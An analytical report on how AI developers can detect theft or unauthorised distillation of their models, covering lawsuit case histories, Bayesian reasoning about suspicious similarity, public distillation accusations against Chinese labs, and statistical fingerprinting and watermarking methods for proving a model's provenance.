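Companies also wait to sue until they have evidence that a competitor is using the stolen material, as Waymo did, so lawsuits can overrepresent thefts discovered by accident. Suppose, hypothetically, that companies find 100 thefts in their own logs and another 10 through accidents that reveal a competitor using the material. If they sue over 10% of the first group and 90% of the second, accidents will account for 9 of the 19 lawsuits (47%) but only 10 of the 110 discovered thefts (9%).

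Many disputes never become public. If Google had only taken Levandowski to private arbitration and not also sued Uber, outsiders might never have heard about the 14,000 files. Companies can also settle before filing anything, or demand that a former employee return the documents.

These accounts come mostly from one side. A complaint is a legal argument, and the lawyer writing it has more reason to describe the note that said "you sly dog you" than to explain how long the company overlooked it. Tesla did not say where its allegations came from. It may have been protecting an informant, or its lawyers may have included only what they thought would help the case.

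### From a chance sign to proof

A glimpse of a screen or a stray drawing proves little until someone connects it to a particular act of copying, as Valeo did. Henz's screenshot showed file names, a folder called "ValeoDocs" and a highlighted search for a variable name that Valeo used only internally. He compared the visible code with Valeo's own, and it appeared identical. Valeo then audited its records and found that Moniruzzaman had sent himself an archive named "gitRepo", a term that was also part of a folder name on the shared screen.

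German police searched his home on 19 May 2022, 72 days after the meeting. They found Valeo's code on his computer and the company's documents and hardware pinned to the walls of his home office. Engadget's *NVIDIA sued for stealing trade secrets after screensharing blunder* reports that he admitted the theft, and that a German court convicted him in September 2023 and ordered him to pay €14,400.

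Proving that Nvidia had used the code was much harder. Nvidia's lawyers wrote in June 2022 that the company had "no interest in Valeo's code" and had found no harm from the engineer's actions, according to BNN Bloomberg. Nvidia also removed his contributions from its software, though Valeo disputed that it had removed them all. Valeo sued twice in Germany without success. In one case, the court found no proof that Nvidia possessed Valeo's secrets. In the other, Valeo withdrew its allegations after a neutral expert's report.

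A US judge was more receptive and ruled that much of the case could go to a jury on circumstantial evidence, including the rapid improvement of Nvidia's parking software between March and June 2023 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Valeo Schalter und Sensoren GmbH v. NVIDIA Corporation*, 2025). The judge rejected claims that relied on a second former Valeo engineer, who had emailed himself a Valeo document in 2020, because nobody disputed his testimony that he hadn't opened it after leaving. An email to a private account therefore shows that a document was copied, but not necessarily that it was used. The companies settled in December 2025, a month before the trial, on undisclosed terms (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data*, 2025).

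Waymo relied more on court-ordered disclosure, in which each side of a lawsuit must give the other relevant documents. In March 2017, Alsup ordered Uber to hand over every downloaded file within about two weeks. Uber reported that it had searched its servers and found none of them. Alsup gave this little weight, because Levandowski could have consulted the files on his own devices while working for Uber, and such misuse "might be virtually untraceable". Levandowski refused to answer most questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

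Disclosure was also slow and incomplete. According to the *Omnibus Order on Extent to Which Accusations re Uber's Litigation Misconduct* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2018), Levandowski delayed the release of the Stroz Friedberg material until an appeals court rejected his arguments in September 2017. Two weeks later, Uber reported finding about 15,000 more of his emails and 85 gigabytes of other documents. In November, federal prosecutors told the judge about a former Uber employee who had accused the company of spying on competitors and destroying evidence. His lawyer had sent Uber a 37-page letter in May, but Waymo had not learned of it during months of disclosure.

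At the trial in February 2018, a forensic expert testified that Levandowski had copied the files from his personal laptop to external devices. Other testimony described him plugging drives in and out for weeks, and none of these drives appeared in Stroz Friedberg's report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trade secret files could be stored anywhere, witnesses in Waymo-Uber trial say*. Investigators can often tell from a computer's records that someone connected a drive, but they need the drive itself to examine its contents.

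Waymo also had to prove that the files were valuable secrets. Its list of 121 claimed secrets had shrunk to eight by the trial. One of its engineers had told the company's lawyers in 2016 that the files were "low value", Courthouse News reported. The companies settled during the trial. Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, received Uber shares worth $245 million, and Uber continued to deny using the secrets, according to Gizmodo.

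Alsup sent the evidence from the civil case to federal prosecutors in May 2017. Levandowski had taken 14,000 engineering files, and prosecutors charged him with 33 counts in 2019. He pleaded guilty to only one, for taking a document that tracked the project's weekly progress, and received an 18-month sentence (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*). President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

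### Which signs would reveal stolen weights

Signs in an employee's behaviour would work just as well for detecting the theft of model weights. Employees may resign evasively, leave in a group for one competitor or suddenly download many files, whatever they are stealing. An AI developer could respond almost exactly as Apple did, by cutting off the employee's access during the resignation meeting and reviewing their logs the next day.

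Cameras and notebooks are useless for stealing a large model. If a screen shows 2,000 numbers at a time, photographing a trillion weights would take 500 million pictures, or nearly 16 years at one per second. A thief has to move the file itself, which monitoring software can detect. But a training method that fits on a few pages is easy to photograph, so a developer could lose its best ideas the way TSMC lost its process documents.

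The kinds of accidents that exposed the use of stolen secrets in these cases are less likely to help AI developers. Waymo's employee could recognise a circuit board in a drawing, and Valeo's engineers could recognise their own code, but nobody would recognise a page of model weights, because it looks like any other list of numbers. An engineer might recognise something in the files stored with the weights, such as unusual layer sizes in a configuration file or the developer's internal name for the model. But a careful thief would rename the model, and common layer sizes would prove little.

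A competitor's AI model also reveals less than a chip or a self-driving car does. Anyone can buy a chip and examine its layers under a microscope, and Waymo's side could inspect Uber's lidar once the court allowed it. A model behind a web service stays on its operator's computers, and customers see only its answers. Otto had to describe its technology to Nevada before testing vehicles there, and Waymo obtained that description with a public records request. A company that runs stolen weights can publicly describe them as its own work without giving anyone the weights to check.

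If a court has jurisdiction over the suspected user, the developer could ask for an order that lets a neutral expert compare the two sets of weights. The result would be much clearer than the arguments over lidar, because an unmodified copy would match number for number. But the developer would first need enough evidence to persuade a judge, and a California court can't easily make a laboratory in another country hand over its files.

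## When a rival's model looks suspiciously similar

A developer may also suspect a theft when it tests a competitor's product. A rival that was well behind may release a model almost as good as the developer's own, or one that writes in the same style and names the developer when asked who made it. The developer's staff will try out a rival's model anyway, so they can notice this without a tip. But companies often build similar models without stealing anything, so the developer has to work out how strongly the similarity suggests theft.

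### Eight explanations

| Explanation | What the rival did | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Copied the developer's model and perhaps trained it further | The developer's storage and network logs; the rival's weights |
| Stolen methods | Trained its own model with the developer's secret techniques | Records of who opened which documents and code |
| Distillation | Trained its model on the answers of the developer's model | The developer's customer accounts |
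| Hired staff | Recruited people who lawfully brought their skills and experience | Public career histories |
| Published research | Followed papers that anyone can read | The papers and the rival's own reports |
| Shared open model | Started from the same free model as the developer | The model's files and licence |
| Shared training data | Trained on the same web pages, some written by AI | Training data, which companies seldom publish |
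| Independent work | Solved the same problems by itself | The rival's records of its experiments |

Several of these can be true at once. A company might hire experienced engineers, start from an open model and distil a competitor's model, all in the same project.

Published methods spread fast. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that almost all the work in 2025 on training language models by reinforcement learning, a kind of automated trial and error, might have drawn on DeepSeek's R1. Two companies that follow the R1 paper may build models that reason in similar ways, even if neither has seen the other's work.

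Using another company's open model can look suspicious even when it is authorised. When Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched its Composer 2 model in 2026, it didn't mention Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. A user of X claimed that Composer 2 was Kimi K2.5 with extra training, and was largely right about its origin. But TechCrunch's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot* reports that Cursor was using Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership.

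### How much similarity proves

Bayes' rule shows how a new piece of evidence should change the probability of theft:

P(theft | similar model) = P(similar | theft) × P(theft) ÷ [P(similar | theft) × P(theft) + P(similar | no theft) × P(no theft)]

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that a certain rival has stolen its weights. A thief would have only a 60% chance of releasing a similar model within six months, because some thieves keep the model private or fail to get it working. A rival that stole nothing would have a 40% chance of doing so.

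Among 1,000 such rivals, 20 would be thieves, and 12 of those would release a similar model. Of the other 980, 392 would also release one. Only 12 of the 404 similar models would come from thieves, so seeing one raises the probability of theft from 2% to about 3%.

The result depends heavily on how often honest rivals catch up:

| Chance of a similar model within six months without theft | Probability of theft after seeing one |
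|---|---|
| 60% | 2% |
| 40% | 3% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 55% |

In the top row, thieves and honest rivals are equally likely to release a similar model, so seeing one tells the developer nothing.

The measured gap between American and Chinese models roughly indicates which row applies. Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the gap ranged from four to 14 months. If lags vary around seven months with a standard deviation of three, about 37% are shorter than six months, close to the 40% in the example.

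If rivals usually took two years to catch up, with a standard deviation of eight months, only about 1.2% would do so within six months. A similar model appearing that soon would then raise the probability of theft to 50%. According to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), China used to be up to five years behind in top-tier AI and now lags by just a few months. A close match would once have been a strong reason for suspicion, but it is now fairly normal.

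The measured gap includes the effect of any past copying, so it isn't a clean base rate. Some Chinese models may have caught up quickly through distillation. If so, the seven-month average is shorter than an honest rival's lag would be, and a developer that relies on it will underestimate how suspicious a close match is.

Developers also compare their models with those of many rivals. If each of ten honest rivals has an independent 10% chance of releasing a surprisingly similar model this year, the chance that at least one does is 65%. A developer that estimates the odds of a coincidence after noticing the most similar model should account for all ten rivals.

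A 3% chance of stolen weights may justify a search of the storage logs, but it is nowhere near enough for a public accusation.

### DeepSeek and OpenAI

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as the leading American models on many tests at a reported fraction of the cost. Technology shares lost almost $1 trillion in value on a single Monday. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained the output of OpenAI's models without authorisation.

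Microsoft's security researchers had seen the suspicious downloads through OpenAI's service in autumn 2024, and Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, notified OpenAI. The warning came months before R1 was released and OpenAI had a similar model to compare with its own.

The public saw very little of the evidence. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said only that Microsoft believed the people involved "may be linked" to DeepSeek. OpenAI said it was reviewing "indications" that DeepSeek might have distilled its models. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence" on television but gave no details. None of these statements included the number of queries or explained how Microsoft had connected the accounts to DeepSeek.

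A year later, OpenAI was more specific in a February 2026 memo to a House of Representatives committee. It said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the queries came from (Taipei Times, 2026). It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically. This is better evidence than a resemblance between two models, but it came from OpenAI's internal review, which outsiders couldn't check.

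DeepSeek gave its own account in September 2025, when *Nature* published its peer-reviewed paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025). In the supplementary material, DeepSeek wrote that it had trained the underlying base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added text generated by OpenAI's models. But it added that some of the web pages contained many answers from those models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

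DeepSeek's researchers also told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Sun called this rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, couldn't be completely sure, but he said that other laboratories had tried to replicate the method and that it probably works well enough without OpenAI's data. That makes an innocent explanation plausible, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek did, and DeepSeek has not published its training data.

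Microsoft's account of the downloads and DeepSeek's account of its training could both be true. DeepSeek's denials cover the base model's training data and R1's reasoning examples. They don't cover the non-reasoning examples used in later stages of training, or whether employees collected OpenAI's answers for some other purpose, such as testing. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft said publicly that DeepSeek had copied any weights.

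### Anthropic's evidence from its own records

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three companies of running campaigns that involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Its staff attributed the campaigns to them by comparing internet addresses, the technical details attached to requests, and the machines that sent them, not by looking for resemblance between models. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people at work on their own services. The table uses the figures Anthropic published.

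| Company | Exchanges | What linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request details that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request details that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request details, infrastructure and timing that fitted its product plans |

MiniMax accounted for nearly 80% of the exchanges. Anthropic detected its campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so there was no model yet to compare with Claude. If Anthropic had waited for a suspiciously similar model to appear, it would have learned of the campaign only after MiniMax had all the answers it needed.

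Individual accounts could look harmless. The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, and Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that they lasted from weeks to months. Over three months, that is about seven exchanges a day, no more than an ordinary customer might send. But Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so its accounts must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. Anthropic recognised the campaigns partly because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, all aimed at one narrow ability.

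The totals may include some innocent traffic. The companies bought access through resellers that mixed their queries with those of unrelated customers, and Anthropic had to separate them. An engineer at a Chinese laboratory may also use Claude just to help write code. The repetitive prompts suggest that somebody wanted the answers for training, which a link to an employee doesn't show by itself.

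The records also don't show how much the rivals' models improved. Klein called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but said Anthropic couldn't quantify them precisely. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are tiny compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens it used to train its V3 base model, but companies use far fewer examples in the later stages of training. DeepSeek reports using about 800,000 for R1, and adding 150,000 well-chosen answers to a set of that size could make a noticeable difference.

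In June 2026 Anthropic also accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign it knew of against its models, according to a Reuters report cited in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). By October it had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

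### Models that give the wrong name

A model can claim to be a rival's without having been copied from it, though users often treat the claim as a confession. In a widely shared test in December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 identified itself as ChatGPT in five of eight attempts. A model answers a question about its name by producing a likely continuation of the conversation, not by inspecting its own weights, and the web contains many conversations in which the AI introduces itself as ChatGPT. Developers usually try to correct wrong answers with extra training or a hidden instruction, which doesn't always work.

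Large companies with no obvious need to steal have had the same problem. In December 2023, Google's Gemini told some users who wrote in Chinese that it was Baidu's chatbot. The same month, xAI's Grok refused a request by citing OpenAI's policy. An xAI engineer said the company had accidentally picked up ChatGPT's output from the web.

In a 2024 study titled "I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus", Li and colleagues tested 27 language models and found that seven (26%) were confused about their identity. They compared the models' outputs and concluded that the confusion came from hallucination, not from copying or reuse.

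A wrong name is therefore poor evidence of stolen weights. A thief has a strong reason to make the model give a new name, and a few hours of extra training is enough to do it. If only 10% of thieves forgot to do this, while 26% of honest developers' models gave a wrong name, a wrong name would make theft slightly less likely. This comparison somewhat understates the evidence, because the 26% includes every kind of wrong name, and a model that consistently names one particular rival is rarer. But distillation or a public dataset of that rival's answers would explain such consistency at least as well as stolen weights.

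### Shared phrases, mistakes and scores

Two models may also share a writing style. In March 2025 Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that its classifiers attributed 74.2% of R1's texts to OpenAI's models. This suggests that R1 was trained on text from OpenAI's models, but that text could have come from web pages in its training data rather than from deliberate distillation.

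Models from different companies also produce surprisingly similar ideas. "Artificial Hivemind" (Jiang et al., 2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group described time as a weaver. So if a rival's model also compares time to a river, that probably isn't a sign of theft.

Shared mistakes seem to be better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because there are many ways to be wrong, but models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (2025) that, on one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree only 33% of the time. The more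 accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Two models may agree on an answer marked wrong because it is tempting or because the answer key has an error.

An unmodified copy of a model should make nearly all the same mistakes as the original. If a rival's model shares only 60% of them, that is evidence against an unmodified copy, although further training could have changed some of a copy's answers. To test for copying, a developer needs much more exact comparisons.

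Matching benchmark profiles are even weaker evidence. A profile is the pattern of a model's scores across tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found in 2024 that a single factor, roughly a model's general ability, explained about 80% of the variation in the scores of dozens of models, so two models with about the same overall ability will usually have similar profiles. A shared weakness on an obscure test that no company trains for would be stronger evidence than similar scores on well-known tests.

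A developer can easily overestimate what these signs prove together. Suppose a wrong name, a familiar style and a set of shared mistakes each triple the odds of theft. If they were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 27 and raise a 3% probability to about 45%. But if all three came from the same AI-written web pages, they would count as only one piece of evidence, and the probability would rise to about 8%.

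### Kimi K3 and the argument about dates

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and claimed it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Analysts had not expected a Chinese model at that level until early 2027. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Fable 5, on an industrial scale.

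Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). China's commerce ministry also cited the short interval between American and Chinese releases (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET).

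The argument is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, so Moonshot had 36 days, not 15. That is still too short to train a frontier model from scratch, but a company can add distilled answers in the last weeks of training. In their September advisory, the US security agencies repeated the accusation and said that Moonshot had used Fable 5's answers in these later stages. Moonshot could also have used answers from older Claude models, which Anthropic had accused it of collecting months earlier.

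A short interval would not count against stolen weights, because a thief could take them before the developer released the model and have a copy running within days. No official publicly accused Moonshot of stealing weights.

K3 arrived earlier than forecast, which is some evidence that something sped Moonshot up. Distillation would explain the early arrival, but so would better engineering or overly pessimistic forecasts.

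### The accused companies and the critics

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it reported Anthropic's findings in February. Most of the public replies since have come from the Chinese government. After the State Department sent American diplomats a cable accusing the same three companies, Collins reported in *‘Extraction and distillation’* an earlier denial by the Chinese embassy in Washington, which said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. In its statement about K3, the commerce ministry said that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, but it didn't name the companies.

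In the United States, many critics found the accusations hypocritical. 404 Media titled its January 2025 article *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole From Us*. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes similar reactions to Anthropic, which had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it downloaded pirated books for training. In the dispute over K3, several AI experts argued that distillation isn't intellectual property theft, because nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

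These objections concern whether distillation is wrong, not whether it took place. A company that trained on pirated books can still have accurate records of who used its service. The fake accounts also broke Anthropic's terms of service, regardless of who owns the model's answers.

A better reason for caution is that OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also used its February findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports that would hold those companies back. *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic pushed strongly for the investigation behind the September advisory. The government's accusations are therefore not fully independent confirmation of theirs. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese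 lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

Anthropic wrote in February that it was making the evidence available, but it published a summary and not the account records. It has some good reasons to withhold the records, which contain customers' data and would show distillers how it catches them. It could instead let an independent auditor examine a sample of the accounts, including some it had judged innocent, and publish how often the auditor agreed with its judgments.

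## Testing whether a suspect model descends from stolen weights

A developer that suspects a rival of running its stolen weights can test the rival's model for a fingerprint, a measurable trait that modified copies of a model keep and unrelated models lack. A fingerprint match can be much stronger evidence than a similar writing style or benchmark score. Its strength depends partly on what the tester can examine. A court-appointed expert may get the rival's weights, but a developer working alone usually gets only the answers any customer can see.

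### How likely is a match by chance?

The tester measures the similarity between the two companies' models with a number called the test statistic. The tester then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of getting a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the companies trained their models independently.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether one model descends from another, based on the order of their units. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units, and rearranging them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Training normally starts from random weights, so there is no reason for unit 17 in one model to resemble unit 17 in another trained separately from scratch. But if someone copies a model and fine-tunes it (trains it further), unit 17 in the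 copy will usually still resemble unit 17 in the original.

The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and measures how closely the pairs follow the original numbering. If a layer had only five units, the pairs from two unrelated models would match the numbering exactly by chance one time in 120. With thousands of units, an exact match by chance is practically impossible.

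One way to get the p-value is to shuffle one model's units at random T times and repeat the comparison after each shuffle:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match at least as well as the original) ÷ (T + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. For their main tests, the researchers used a statistic whose distribution they could calculate, which gives far smaller p-values without millions of shuffles. They compared 21 models of the same design, or 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematical version of Meta's Llama 2. Its developers fine-tuned it on 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Meta used to train Llama 2.

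Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that Miqu, the model that a Mistral customer's employee leaked, descends from Llama 2. This result shows that a match is evidence of shared ancestry, which can be innocent. If a developer and its rival start from the same open model, their models will match even though neither stole anything. A match is much more incriminating if the developer trained its model from scratch and never released the weights.

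A distilled model counts as independent in this test because its weights have a different random starting point, even if it learned from the developer's answers. The test can therefore help a developer tell stolen weights from distillation, which simpler comparisons of answers can't do reliably. In the same experiments, the original LLaMA's word predictions were closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama's were, even though CodeLlama is a programming model derived from Llama 2 and Meta had trained the original LLaMA separately.

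### From a match to a probability of theft

The probability of theft depends on the test result, how suspicious the developer was beforehand, the test's detection rate (the share of real copies it flags), and its false positive rate (the share of unrelated models it flags). A p-value of 0.001 therefore doesn't mean that there is a 99.9% chance of theft.

In the earlier illustration, a surprisingly similar rival model raised the probability of stolen weights to about 3%. Suppose the developer now runs a test that detects 90% of copies, and gets a match:

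| False positive rate | Probability of stolen weights after a match |
|---|---|
| 5% | 36% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 96.5% |
| 0.01% | 99.6% |

Suppose a developer starts with a 3% probability that a rival's model descends from its stolen weights. If a test with a 5% false positive rate finds a match, the rival is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. If the false positive rate is 0.1%, a match gives the developer a strong case. If the test finds no match, the probability falls to about 0.3%.

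False positives become a bigger problem when a developer screens many models. If it tests 1,000 unrelated models at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it should expect one false match, and the chance of at least one is 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, it can use the Bonferroni correction, which means dividing 1% by 1,000 and counting only p-values below 0.00001 as matches. Getting a p-value that low by shuffling would take about 100,000 shuffles per model.

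It is also hard to show that a method's false positive rate is as low as 0.1%. A method that makes no mistakes on n independent pairs of unrelated models could still plausibly have a true rate as high as 3/n, so researchers would need to test about 3,000 such pairs without an error. Most studies of fingerprints use far fewer. The main tests by Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem because their false positive rate follows mathematically from the random starting weights.

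### With the suspect's weights

A thief can defeat the basic unit-order test by rearranging the units. Zhu and colleagues' second version withstands this, but its p-values are no longer mathematically guaranteed. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) instead uses quantities that stay the same when a thief rearranges the weights.

Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine which earlier words matter for the next one. In each layer, two tables of weights, the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K, control this. A thief can multiply W_Q by some matrix C and adjust W_K to compensate. Nearly every number in both tables changes, but the model works exactly as before. The SELF method combines the tables in two ways:

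A = W_Q × W_Kᵀ

B = W_Qᵀ × W_K

Here ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. The thief's change cancels out in A because C is multiplied by its inverse. B changes, but its eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space, stay the same. A has similar numbers, called singular values, which also stay the same if the thief reorders the model's internal dimensions.

The tester takes the 256 largest singular values of A and the 256 largest eigenvalues of B from each of the first eight layers, and rescales each list to a standard length. This gives 4,096 numbers per model. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers, and a distance below 24 counts as a match.

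The researchers tested SELF on versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. A compressed copy of Llama 2 was at a distance of 0.02 from the original, and Llemma was at 12.7. The closest unrelated model was at 34.5. The hardest case was a pruned copy, which its developers had cut from 7 billion weights to 1.3 billion. Its distance was 23.3, just below the threshold. SELF also matched a merged model, made by combining the weights of three others, to each of those three.

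On a benchmark of 65 models, SELF detected 97.9% of related models with a 1% false positive rate. It missed a model that contained only a small share of another model's weights. The researchers chose its threshold of 24 partly because it gave the highest accuracy on this benchmark, so SELF may do somewhat worse on new models.

SELF matched three models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. The matches were to the original Qwen and Llama models, not to R1. A developer whose model a rival has distilled should therefore not expect SELF to match the rival's model to its own.

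Other methods run both models on the same texts and compare their internal activity. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one pair, the first sentence states that parallel lines "never" intersect and the other that they "always" do. The tester compares how the changed word redirects each model's attention. Fine-tuned and pruned copies of Llama 2 scored at least 0.98 for similarity to the original, on a scale from 0 to 1.

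The paper's accuracy figures imply that a threshold of 0.25 would flag eight of 33 unrelated models, a false positive rate of 24%, although its summary gives scores below 0.22 for unrelated models. A threshold of 0.9 would flag none of the unrelated models but would miss eight of 36 real descendants.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports even worse results for AttnDiff. At a threshold of 0.5, AttnDiff wrongly matched 71% of unrelated pairs, and REEF, an older method, wrongly matched all of them. Both methods use a similarity measure called CKA, whose scores can be badly inflated when there are few test texts and many internal values. Two sets of random numbers scored 0.976. A correction reduced this to 0.001, but unrelated language models still averaged 0.69 with it, probably because training on similar text makes their internal activity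 similar.

Tang and colleagues propose a method called TrFP, which measures how much each layer changes the signal passing through it. If h is the list of numbers entering a layer and h′ is the list leaving it, the main measurement is

relative change = length of (h′ − h) ÷ length of h

TrFP also records how this value varies between neighbouring layers and how far the signal has moved since the start. It made no errors on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. But those pairs came from only seven families of models, which can form 21 combinations. If each combination counts as one independent comparison, the true false positive rate could be as high as 13%. It may be far lower, but 21 comparisons are too few to establish a rate of 0.1%. Each team also found that its own method did best overall, so a neutral comparison would be more convincing.

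### With output probabilities

Some online services report the probability the model assigned to each word. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) uses these probabilities to check whether a suspect model has memorised texts that the developer planted in its own model before the theft.

The developer fine-tunes its model on 100 ordinary news texts and trains a separate reference model on similar ones. When it later finds a suspect, it makes several altered versions of each planted text by replacing some of the words. A model that has memorised the original should find it noticeably more probable than the altered versions. The developer makes the same comparison with the reference model, to allow for texts that are simply easy to predict:

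score = [L_S(original) − average L_S(altered)] − [L_R(original) − average L_R(altered)]

L is the logarithm of the probability, S is the suspect model and R is the reference model. The developer sets the passing score so that only 5% of similar, unplanted texts would pass, then counts how many planted texts pass.

The researchers marked four models with each of two sets of news texts. In each of the eight marked versions, 97 to 100 of the 100 texts passed. After fine-tuning on other data, 15 to 98 passed, and after pruning, 13 to 72 did. The mark also survived merging when the marked model contributed only a tenth of the mixture.

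Even 15 passes out of 100 texts can be strong evidence that a model is marked. The 5% false positive rate applies to each text separately, so an unmarked model should pass about five. If the texts are independent, it would pass 15 or more only about once in 7,000 tests.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, have a test that requires no planted mark. Developers usually shuffle their training data at random, and models remember texts from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. The developer therefore checks whether the suspect's probabilities for the training texts rise with their position in the developer's own training run. For n texts and a correlation of r, the test statistic is

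t = r × √((n − 2) ÷ (1 − r²))

A correlation of 0.01 is far too small to notice in a few examples. With 10,000 texts it gives t = 1, which could easily occur by chance, but with a million texts it gives t = 10, which would occur by chance less than once in 10²² tests.

A rival that trained on exactly the same texts would have shuffled them differently, so shared data doesn't cause false positives. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, and the p-value was at most about one in 100 million for all but six. The test works only if the developer kept a record of its training order. A match shows that the suspect model depends in some way on the developer's training run, but that could in principle result from distillation rather than stolen weights.

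### With text alone

Many services return only text, so *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) plants invented facts in a model and checks whether a suspect model's answers contain them. The researchers made up two families with six members in total, gave each person a job, habits and relatives, and wrote more than 300 short texts about them. They then trained the model on these texts repeatedly.

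To test a suspect, the developer gives it the first half of each text and measures how many words and phrases its continuation shares with the real second half. It does the same with ordinary texts that it never planted. The score is

probability that a random planted text gets a higher overlap than a random ordinary text

A score of 50% is no better than chance. Three marked models each scored 100%, and an unmarked Llama 2 scored 55%. After fine-tuning on other data, the marked models scored between 62% and 100%, and merging barely weakened the mark. The lowest scores are so close to the unmarked model's that a developer would need to test many unmarked models to know how unusual 62% is.

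*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes TOPF, a method that tests a suspect model from its text answers, without a planted mark or access to the model's probabilities. The suspect model answers about 20 questions. The developer's model and three public models then each calculate the probability of every word in the answers. A small neural network, trained to recognise patterns in these probabilities, estimates whether the answers are closer to the developer's model than to the public ones.

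Across six models, TOPF detected between 54% and 100% of descendants at a false positive rate of 3%. If it detects 90% of descendants at that false positive rate, a match raises the probability that a suspect model is a descendant from 3% to only about 48%. Fine-tuning and merging also make descendants harder to recognise. The researchers recommend using TOPF as supporting evidence, not definitive proof.

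| Method | What the tester needs | Mark planted before the theft? | After fine-tuning | After pruning | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | No | Found all related pairs | – | – |
| SELF | Weights | No | Found all listed copies | Found all, one narrowly | Missed one with a very small share |
| TrFP | Internal activity | No | Similarity above 0.99 | 0.88 or more | About 0.80 |
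| EverTracer | Word probabilities | Yes | 15 to 98 of 100 texts | 13 to 72 of 100 texts | Mark survived |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Word probabilities | No | Strong evidence for all but six of over 40 | – | – |
| TOPF | Text | No | Weaker | – | Weaker |
| KinGuard | Text | Yes | Scores of 62% to 100% | – | Close to 100% |

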